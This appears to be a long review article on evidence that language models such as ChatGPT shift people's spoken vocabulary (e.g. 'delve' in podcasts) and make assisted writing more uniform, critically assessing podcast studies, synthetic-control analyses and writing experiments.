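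To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo edit scientific abstracts, with instructions such as "Please polish this text". If a share $p_h$ of the original abstracts contains a word and a share $p_m$ of the edited ones does, the word's score is

$$\ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} - \ln\frac{p_h}{1-p_h}$$

A word that appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions scores 3.2. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so editing multiplied its odds of appearing in an abstract by more than 50. The researchers also used a language model to discard irrelevant uses of the words, such as "Swift" in "Taylor Swift".

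### Estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT

A rise in "delve" after November 2022 doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it. Yakura and colleagues therefore used synthetic control, a method from economics in which a weighted mix of unaffected cases stands in for what would otherwise have happened. Here, the cases are other words:

1. Take words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Leave out the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", because speakers might be replacing them with it.
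2. Keep the 100 words whose monthly frequency was most like that of "delve" over the six years before the release.
3. Give each word $j$ a weight $w_j$. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Choose them so that the weighted average follows "delve" as closely as possible before the release.
4. Continue the same average after the release and compare it with the real frequency of "delve".

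If $y_{j,t}$ is the logarithm of the share of episodes that contain word $j$ in month $t$, the estimate for "delve" is

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j w_j\,y_{j,t}$$

In science and technology podcasts, the words with the largest weights were "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). They have little to do with "delve" and are in the mix only because their combined frequency followed a similar curve. (Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* described the mix as one of synonyms such as "examine" and "explore", but the current method deliberately excludes close synonyms.)

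"Dose" is a questionable choice. Talk of vaccines probably made the word more common in 2021, and its decline as that talk faded would have lowered the estimate and exaggerated the rise in "delve". The effect can't be large, though, because the unadjusted rate of "delve" in these podcasts rose by a factor of about 1.5, close to the 1.44 that the method gives.

This is how far "delve" was above or below the estimate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

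| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| All categories | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |

To check whether chance could explain the first figure, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 control words, as if ChatGPT had affected that word instead. "Delve" departed further from its estimate after ChatGPT's release than any control word did, relative to how closely each estimate had fitted before. This gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.010. Other ways of choosing or weighting the control words gave p-values from 0.04 to 0.09. The evidence for a rise is therefore fairly good in science and technology, weaker in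 business, and absent in sports. In the sample of all categories, the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

"Delve" is also an extreme case. Among the 36 words in the top 1% by score, 28 grew faster relative to their estimates after the release, 13 of them clearly. These included "showcase", "innovative", "boast" and "meticulous". On average, growth sped up by about 7% a year, or roughly 11% over the 18 months.

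### The same podcasts before and after

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied a much smaller sample but compared the same shows over time. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 from each of 17 popular podcasts, mostly about science and technology. The 1,326 episodes total 22.1 million words, and 20 of the 34 AI-associated words they looked for appear in them. Here are some of those 20 words, with counts calculated from the paper's rates.

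| Word | Uses before 2022 | Uses after 2022 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 16 | 41 | +141% |
| boast | 9 | 23 | +140% |
| meticulous | 5 | 12 | +126% |
| delve | 32 | 50 | +47% |
| align | 205 | 298 | +37% |
| significant | 434 | 542 | +17% |
| realm | 243 | 213 | −18% |
| crucial | 208 | 167 | −25% |
| groundbreaking | 35 | 22 | −41% |

Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, but only five of the increases were statistically significant, and the increase for "delve" wasn't one of them. "Realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. In the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied, however, "crucial" and "groundbreaking" were among the words whose growth sped up most clearly. The two studies' results therefore match better on the general direction than on individual words.

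Anderson and colleagues report that use of the AI-associated words rose by an average equivalent to 23%, with more weight on words that had enough uses to measure reliably. Use of 87 of their synonyms rose by only 3%. However, these figures come from raw counts, and the later transcripts are about 6% longer. Correcting for length reduces the 23% to about 16% and turns the synonyms' small rise into a small fall. The 16% is still statistically significant by the paper's test, but that test treats every use of a word as independent, when a single guest who is fond of "boast" could account for several of its 23 later uses.

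Anderson and colleagues point out that "align" may also have risen because podcast guests talk more about aligning AI with human values. Without that word, the corrected average is about 15%.

These studies cover only English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words had become significantly more common while comparable words had not, but it counted words in news articles, which models may have helped to write.

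### Words picked up from a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment to test directly whether people repeat a chatbot's words. In April 2026, they recruited 500 people online, excluded four with colour vision deficiency, and had the rest play a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They had preregistered the study, which means they published their plan before collecting the data.

In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at six pictures and exchanged typed messages with the chatbot to work out which one it was describing. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup" or "repair" instead of "fix". They chose the word from each pair at random for each participant. After every round, the participant described the correct picture aloud.

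Participants then spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles before describing three new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for an imaginary future player. They used the chatbot's words 36 percentage points more often than the alternatives. If everyone had used one word or the other, that would be a split of 68% to 32%. When they later had to choose between the two words for each picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

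Because the words were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that a chatbot can change what people say a few minutes later. It doesn't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. Participants had also described pictures aloud during the game, so some may have been repeating their own earlier wording. "Mug" is an everyday word, whereas saying "delve" may make a speaker sound formal or, by now, like a chatbot.

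People also pick up words from each other, and Yakura and colleagues describe the effect they found as similar in size to those in studies of human conversation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people matched a partner's vocabulary more closely if they believed the partner was a computer. But Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted to the model's style about as much as they would to another person's, while ChatGPT adapted to its users far more than people normally do.

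A chatbot could still have more influence than a human partner by saying more. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogues with language learners, adjusts for this by dividing the number of words a learner adopts by the number of new words the partner introduces.

The influence may also be limited to particular words. In the *Mind the Style* (2026) experiment, participants' language was related to that of a chatbot called NAVI only in certain categories, such as words about social life or space. They didn't broadly adopt its vocabulary or style. This is compatible with the results of the guessing game, which tested nine words that participants needed to describe the pictures.

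### Other explanations for the rise in speech

People can pick up a chatbot's words, but something else could have caused these words to increase in podcasts. Many of them were already becoming more common in writing before 2022. Anderson and colleagues suggest that models may have amplified an existing trend, but don't claim that models caused the change.

Synthetic control accounts for a steady earlier trend, but not for a word that was about to spread faster anyway. Yakura and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with 28 earlier months as pretend release dates. The average speed-up for the 36 words was larger at the real date than at any pretend one. This is useful, but weaker evidence than 28 independent tests would be. Each test looked at the 18 months after the pretend release, so the periods overlap heavily, and only two that don't overlap fit in the data.

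The choice of words is a bigger problem for Anderson and colleagues. Their list came from research on words that had become much more common in writing since ChatGPT's release. If some words had become fashionable in both writing and speech for other reasons, the list would have included them too. Yakura and colleagues scored words only by how models edit text, so a word's later popularity couldn't affect whether they included it.

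Scripts could still have got past the screening. The average episode lasts 54 minutes, and the software checked only a stretch from the middle. But an episode counts as containing "delve" if the word occurs anywhere in it, so one scripted sentence in the introduction, such as "Today we delve into the history of salt", is enough. Suppose a tenth of the episodes have scripted parts and all episodes were equally likely to contain "delve" before ChatGPT. If the episodes with scripts became 5.4 times as likely to contain it and the rest didn't change, the share of all episodes containing it would rise by 44%. A 5.4-fold increase is possible, since "delve" became nearly 15 times as common in academic writing between 2022 and 2024. Counting words only in the stretch the software checked would show how much of the rise comes from introductions and advertisements.

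The people who make podcasts may have changed too. The large sample draws on 38,294 shows, half of which contributed five episodes or fewer. If the shows that started after 2022 were more formal, formal words would have become more common without anyone changing how they speak. The control words can't correct for this because they exclude the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, which tend to be formal. Yakura and colleagues found the same rise in "delve" after removing the ten shows that used it most, so a few shows can't explain the rise, though a broader change in who makes podcasts could.

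Anderson and colleagues' design has a smaller version of the same problem. They matched the number of episodes but not their length, and the *Lex Fridman* podcast grew from 21% of the words before 2022 to 31% afterwards. The guests also changed. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same speakers for years and record how much AI-written text they encounter. Anderson and colleagues call this extremely difficult.

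Some speakers may have learned the words from other people or from articles that a model helped to write. Pew Research Center found that such words have also become more common on the web, so even people who never use a chatbot will have read more of them. This would still be an indirect influence of models on speech. Neither podcast study recorded who used chatbots, so neither can separate direct from indirect influence.

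The later fall in the use of "delve" is some of the best evidence that its popularity was connected with ChatGPT. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, it multiplied the odds of finding "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5 made the word slightly rarer than in the originals. The press and social media had meanwhile made "delve" famous as a sign of AI writing, so the fall, like the word's decline in writing, could be due to people deliberately avoiding it as well as to newer models. It would be a coincidence for an ordinary fashion to rise and fall so closely in step with the models. The fall also contradicts an earlier version of the paper, which suggested that models' habits were becoming "irreversibly embedded" in human culture.

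The evidence makes it likely that models have influenced the vocabulary of people who talk about science and technology in public. The 44% figure for "delve" probably overestimates the change in spontaneous speech, because it includes any contribution from scripts and new shows.

### Compared with ordinary change

The use of "delve" in speech rose by about half, which is tiny compared with its rise in academic writing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that most of the increase in writing probably comes from people using models as a tool.

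The change in speech would be hard for a listener to notice. At 150 words a minute, someone listening to the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied would have heard "delve" about once every 38 hours before 2022 and once every 26 hours afterwards. Combined use of the 20 AI-associated words rose 4%, from 214 to 223 per million words. This is much smaller than the average increase per word because some of the most common words on the list were used less.

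Other words changed at least as much for ordinary reasons. Among all the words Yakura and colleagues examined in science and technology podcasts, not just ChatGPT's favourite words, "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus" fell most steeply, while "gpu" and "python" rose with interest in machine learning. Half of the 3,535 words sped up or slowed down by at least 3.5% a year relative to their estimates, so a speed-up of 7%, the average for ChatGPT's favourite words, is not remarkable for any one word. It is more surprising that 28 of the 36 favourite words moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand if the words changed independently.

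In Florida State University's *On-screen and now IRL*, Juzek calls the changes "pretty remarkable" by historical standards because so many words became more common in such a short time. But the study doesn't include an earlier period of speech for comparison, and it isn't unusual for adults to change their vocabulary within a few years. McGill University's *Analysis of more than a century's worth of political speeches challenges theory* (2025) describes research in which speakers of all ages adopted new meanings of words, though older speakers sometimes took two or three years longer than younger ones.

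### A few new words or less variety?

Using a word more often doesn't necessarily make language less varied. Suppose speakers say "explore" 90% of the time and "delve" 10%, and the split later becomes 80/20. The entropy of their choice rises from 0.33 to 0.50 nats, so their speech has become less predictable. Variety would fall only if "delve" replaced most uses of "explore". *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) makes the same distinction and points out that a claim about lost diversity needs evidence that the competing alternatives have become less diverse.

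So far, the evidence from speech doesn't show homogenisation. If the words ChatGPT favours were replacing the ones it avoids, the avoided words would have become rarer in the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied, and they did not. Speech could still homogenise in other ways, for instance if different speakers began choosing the same words in the same situations, but counting how many episodes contain a word can't detect that.

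The podcast studies also can't show whether people have adopted the models' grammar. Yakura and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and "and" from the transcripts and reduced the rest to their stems, so "delving" and "delves" count as the same word. That makes sense for measuring vocabulary, but it erases the participial clauses and nominalisations that assistants overuse. In Scientific American's article, the sociologist James Evans, who was not involved in the research, says that word counts are the right method for now but that researchers may later need to study sentence structure and how people present ideas. Because the recordings already exist, researchers could compare participial clauses in speech before and after 2022 just by processing the transcripts differently.

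## Does writing with an assistant make people's texts more alike?

When people write with an assistant, the model's words can go straight into the text, so the result can change even if the writers keep their old habits. A simple calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a writer's own sentences average $x$ words, the model's average $m$, and the model supplies a share $\lambda$ of the sentences. The finished text then averages $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda m$ words per sentence. If all writers take the same share from the same model, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their texts become

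$$\mu' = (1-\lambda)\mu + \lambda m, \qquad \sigma' = (1-\lambda)\sigma$$

The ten imaginary writers in the table of sentence lengths had a mean of 20 words and a standard deviation of 7.7. If a model that always writes 28-word sentences supplied 35% of each writer's text, the mean would rise to 22.8 and the standard deviation would fall to 5.0. The spread would shrink whatever the model's style, but the mean would stay at 20 only if the model also averaged 20 words per sentence. So a loss of spread doesn't by itself show that texts are moving towards the human average.

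### Essays with a base model and with an assistant

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci and one with text-davinci-003, which had been through preference training. Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They used the two models about equally, with davinci supplying 36% of the characters in the essays written with it and text-davinci-003 supplying 32%.

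Another model then summarised each essay as a list of key points. Padmakumar and He measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped for essays on the same topic.

| Measure | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of key points between essays (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points left after merging similar ones | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Share of five-word phrases that are distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

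Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than essays people wrote alone, though the difference was small. Essays written with the base model did not differ significantly from those written alone. But they fell between the other two groups on all three measures, so the base model may have had an effect too small to detect with 100 essays.

The similarity came from the model's text, and the text that people typed themselves was no more repetitive when they had a model's help. The five continuations that the tuned model offered at once overlapped nearly twice as much as the base model's (0.20 against 0.11), and its phrases often repeated the question's wording. The greater overlap fits the evidence that preference training reduces variety, but the tuned model, text-davinci-003, also came from a newer base model than davinci, which could have contributed.

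### Borrowed ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, tested whether ideas alone have this effect. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story. One group wrote without help. The others could ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence idea or up to five, but couldn't copy and paste them. Nearly nine in ten of those with access asked for at least one idea.

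A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Stories from the one-idea group scored 5% higher for novelty than the unaided stories, and those from the five-idea group scored 8% higher. The five-idea group's stories also scored 9% higher for "usefulness", meaning how publishable and suitable for the audience they were. Nearly all the benefit went to the less inventive writers, as measured by a test of naming unrelated words.

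The stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.9 points higher with one idea and 0.7 points higher with up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. Stories by writers who saw an idea were over 4 points more similar to that idea than unaided stories were to an idea given to someone else on the same topic. Each request produced a new idea, which probably limited how similar the stories became. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by accepting help but the stories as a whole become less varied.

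*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), an experiment on metaphors, also found that variety fell mainly when the model supplied the ideas. When people still came up with the ideas themselves, the variety among different groups of writers remained even with the model's help.

Current models have a similar effect, but it may depend on how people use them. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), 247 people wrote an argumentative and a creative essay, working alone, with one model (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both models. Help from one model made people's ideas more alike. With both models, people's ideas were about as varied as when people wrote alone, and the essays were still better than those written alone. This result is surprising because models from different companies often give similar answers. The study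 needs to be repeated, because only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays, and uneven losses between groups could have affected the comparison.

An assistant can add variety within each text without making the texts differ more from one another. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories combined 3.45 genres on average when people wrote alone and 4.07 when the model did most of the creative work. But the assisted stories relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

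### Indian and American writers

Shared suggestions can also reduce differences between groups. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans'.

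The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. This could happen without the two groups' typical styles coming any closer. If embeddings all have length 1 and the two groups' average embeddings are $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the average similarity is

$$\bar a\cdot\bar b = |\bar a|\,|\bar b|\cos\theta$$

A group's average embedding is longer when its texts are more alike. The similarity between groups therefore rises if the texts within each group become more alike, even if the angle $\theta$ between the average embeddings stays the same. Texts did become more alike within both nationalities.

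A different test gives better evidence that the groups converged. Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to identify whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Greater uniformity within each group should have made this easier, but accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the emails, which mention no food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Only 65 emails were written with suggestions, so the size of the drop for emails is uncertain.

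To see which group's writing moved toward the other's, the researchers compared assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. The Indians had accepted more of the model's text, which could explain part of the gap. The change in vocabulary was more clearly one-sided. Without suggestions, the Indians repeated words more often than the Americans did, but suggestions removed this difference by making the Indians' vocabulary more varied while leaving the Americans' unchanged.

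Some suggestions were Western. The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Sushi was the favourite food in three Indian essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. The share of Indians who chose Christmas rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%, but descriptions of the same festival changed more noticeably. Essays about Diwali written without the model described the worship of Lakshmi, while those written with it had more general remarks about family gatherings and gifts.

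### When a model rewrites the whole text

Many people write a draft themselves and ask an assistant to polish it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice in three studies, using seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. It is the largest investigation of whether writing with an assistant makes texts more alike, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026.

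The measure of style was a "writing complexity" score, which combines five features. Here are the values for the sentence "The cat saw the dog".

| Feature | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson index | Chance that two words drawn from the text are the same | 0.10 |
| Shannon entropy | Unpredictability of a word drawn from the text | 1.33 nats |
| Type-token ratio | Different words divided by total words | 0.80 |
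| Hapax legomena | Words that occur only once | 3 |
| Dependency length | Average distance between grammatically linked words | 1.25 |

The first four features depend on length as well as style, because a longer text repeats more words. If rewriting made texts more similar in length, that could explain some of the lost variance.

Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 computer science abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how the variance of the complexity score changed under two of the rewriting instructions.

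| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Improve syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper gives the range of significant reductions in variance as 21% to 50%, although the 18% reduction in its table was also significant. A 21% to 50% reduction in variance is an 11% to 29% reduction in standard deviation. The one increase just missed significance on the paper's main test, but a second method gave a confidence interval that did not include zero change. Rewriting therefore usually narrows the range of styles, but not with every model and instruction.

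The two sets of texts differ only in the rewriting, so this experiment shows that the rewriting caused the effect. The effect is probably larger than in ordinary use, because nobody reviewed the changes or rejected any of them.

Sourati and colleagues reported that the rewrites mostly kept their meaning. 87% had a similarity above 0.95 to the original, and four of the researchers read 20 pairs and rated nearly all of them very similar. The 0.95 threshold is less strict than it sounds, because unaided stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI embeddings, had an average similarity of 0.83 to ideas their writers had never seen. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives an example of an edit that reversed the writer's meaning. The writer had said that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, and a model asked to correct only the grammar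 changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

### What the edits hide about the author

Writing style can reveal something about who wrote a text. In their second study, Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict authors' traits from speeches in the US Congress, student essays, reactions to news stories and Facebook posts. They then applied the programs to rewritten versions of the texts. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms.

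| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

The average fall was about 6 points, which is substantial because the programs were not much better than guessing to begin with. Rewriting removed 85% of their advantage over guessing for age and 36% to 52% for the other traits. The programs' errors also tended to classify authors as older, male and Democratic.

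Some of this information may have survived the rewriting. The programs had learned only from original texts, so they could have misjudged ages if rewriting made everyone sound older by the same amount. The younger authors might still sound younger than the rest, and a program trained on rewritten texts could pick up some of these differences.

The third study examined which cues had weakened, and the paper sometimes overstates the change. It lists the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost because it was no longer statistically significant, but the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between gender and negative emotion words weakened much more, from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09. Other cues remained, including the use of negative emotion words by more neurotic authors.

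### Before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues also tracked the variance of their complexity score month by month from 2018. They used 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The variance declined after ChatGPT's release in all three, but in different ways:

- Among the abstracts, it was already falling, and the decline became nearly three times as fast.
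- Among the Reddit stories, there was no clear earlier trend and no sudden drop, but a steady decline began.
- Among the news articles, it had been rising slightly, then dropped suddenly and continued to fall. The evidence for the continued fall is weak (p = 0.049).

These are associations, and the kinds of people who post stories or submit papers may also have changed. The abstracts come from a field that grew rapidly. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, presents the whole collection of 880,000 texts as evidence that models are "making writing styles more similar". Nearly 780,000 of those texts belong to the time series, which can't establish that models caused the change.

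The researchers tried to strengthen the connection by testing whether the share of texts flagged by the detector Binoculars predicted later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months to predict each month, in a series of only 83 months. Most of those months came before ChatGPT, when nearly all the flagged texts must have been false alarms, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of real model use.

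Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared English online news from 2018 and 2024 and found more of the words typical of model output, but also higher vocabulary diversity on one measure. This doesn't contradict the decline on Patch, because they measured variety within articles rather than between them.

### Towards the average or towards the model?

If assistants pulled texts towards the average human style, they would add adjectives to plain texts and remove them from ornate ones, leaving the mean unchanged. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* examined such changes using 86 student essays from 2021, each with expert feedback and a second draft by the student. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same feedback.

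In most cases, the students changed their use of each part of speech by less than 5%. The models used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. Even when told to make only minimal edits, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' revisions shifted the essays' meaning slightly and in many directions, while all three models shifted it much further and in the same direction.

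That is a shift in the mean, which van Nuenen also found in rewritten personal stories. Sourati and colleagues' time series fits the same pattern, since the average of their complexity features rose while the variance fell. *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, which used the much older GPT-2 as a writing aid, found that assisted texts lay between human and machine texts in complexity, as expected if writers mix their own style with the model's. The evidence therefore suggests that writing moves towards the model's own style and becomes less varied.

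A text changes more when the model writes more of it. In another experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who had it generate much of their text formed a tight cluster away from the unaided ones. These people also took a neutral position 69% more often and felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were just as satisfied with them. Essays by people who used the model mainly for information or advice were as scattered as the unaided ones. But participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may already have had less to say about the question.

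### Help for second-language writers

People writing in a second language may use an assistant precisely to sound more like other writers. Kobak and colleagues point out that models can help researchers in non-English-speaking countries edit their papers. Reviewers may pay more attention to the results if the grammar doesn't distract them, and little is lost if two methods sections sound alike.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions mainly helped people write faster. Indian participants finished each task 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, but each accepted suggestion sped the Indians up less, and they had to modify suggestions in more tasks. Grammar didn't improve significantly in the Indian essays, so error correction can't explain why they became more like American ones.

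Editing can also remove harmless traces of a writer's first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that signs of authors' native languages in research abstracts weakened more when a model rewrote the abstracts than they did between the years before language models and the years after. The paper calls the effect of rewriting an upper bound, because not all authors use models and those who do may edit only parts of an abstract.

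These traces can be valuable where variety matters. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, second-language writers produced a more varied collection of metaphors than native English speakers, and the most varied collection came from second-language writers working in their native languages. The paper suggests letting people work with an assistant in their own language and then translating the result. They would still get help with English, but after choosing their ideas.

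### After the assistant is gone

If the similarity comes only from text and ideas that the model supplies, it should disappear when people write alone again. Padmakumar and He found support for this, since the text people typed themselves didn't become more repetitive, even within an assisted essay. They caution that repeated use might have a different effect.

In the picture-guessing game, people carried a chatbot's words into later speech, but they were tested only minutes after the conversation. Sourati and colleagues suggest that writers could also absorb the style by reading it, without using a model themselves. Like Padmakumar and He, Doshi and Hauser, and Agarwal and colleagues, they did not follow people who had used an assistant for months and then stopped. Handwritten exam essays from before and after 2022 would be a good place to look for a lasting change, because students write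 them without help.
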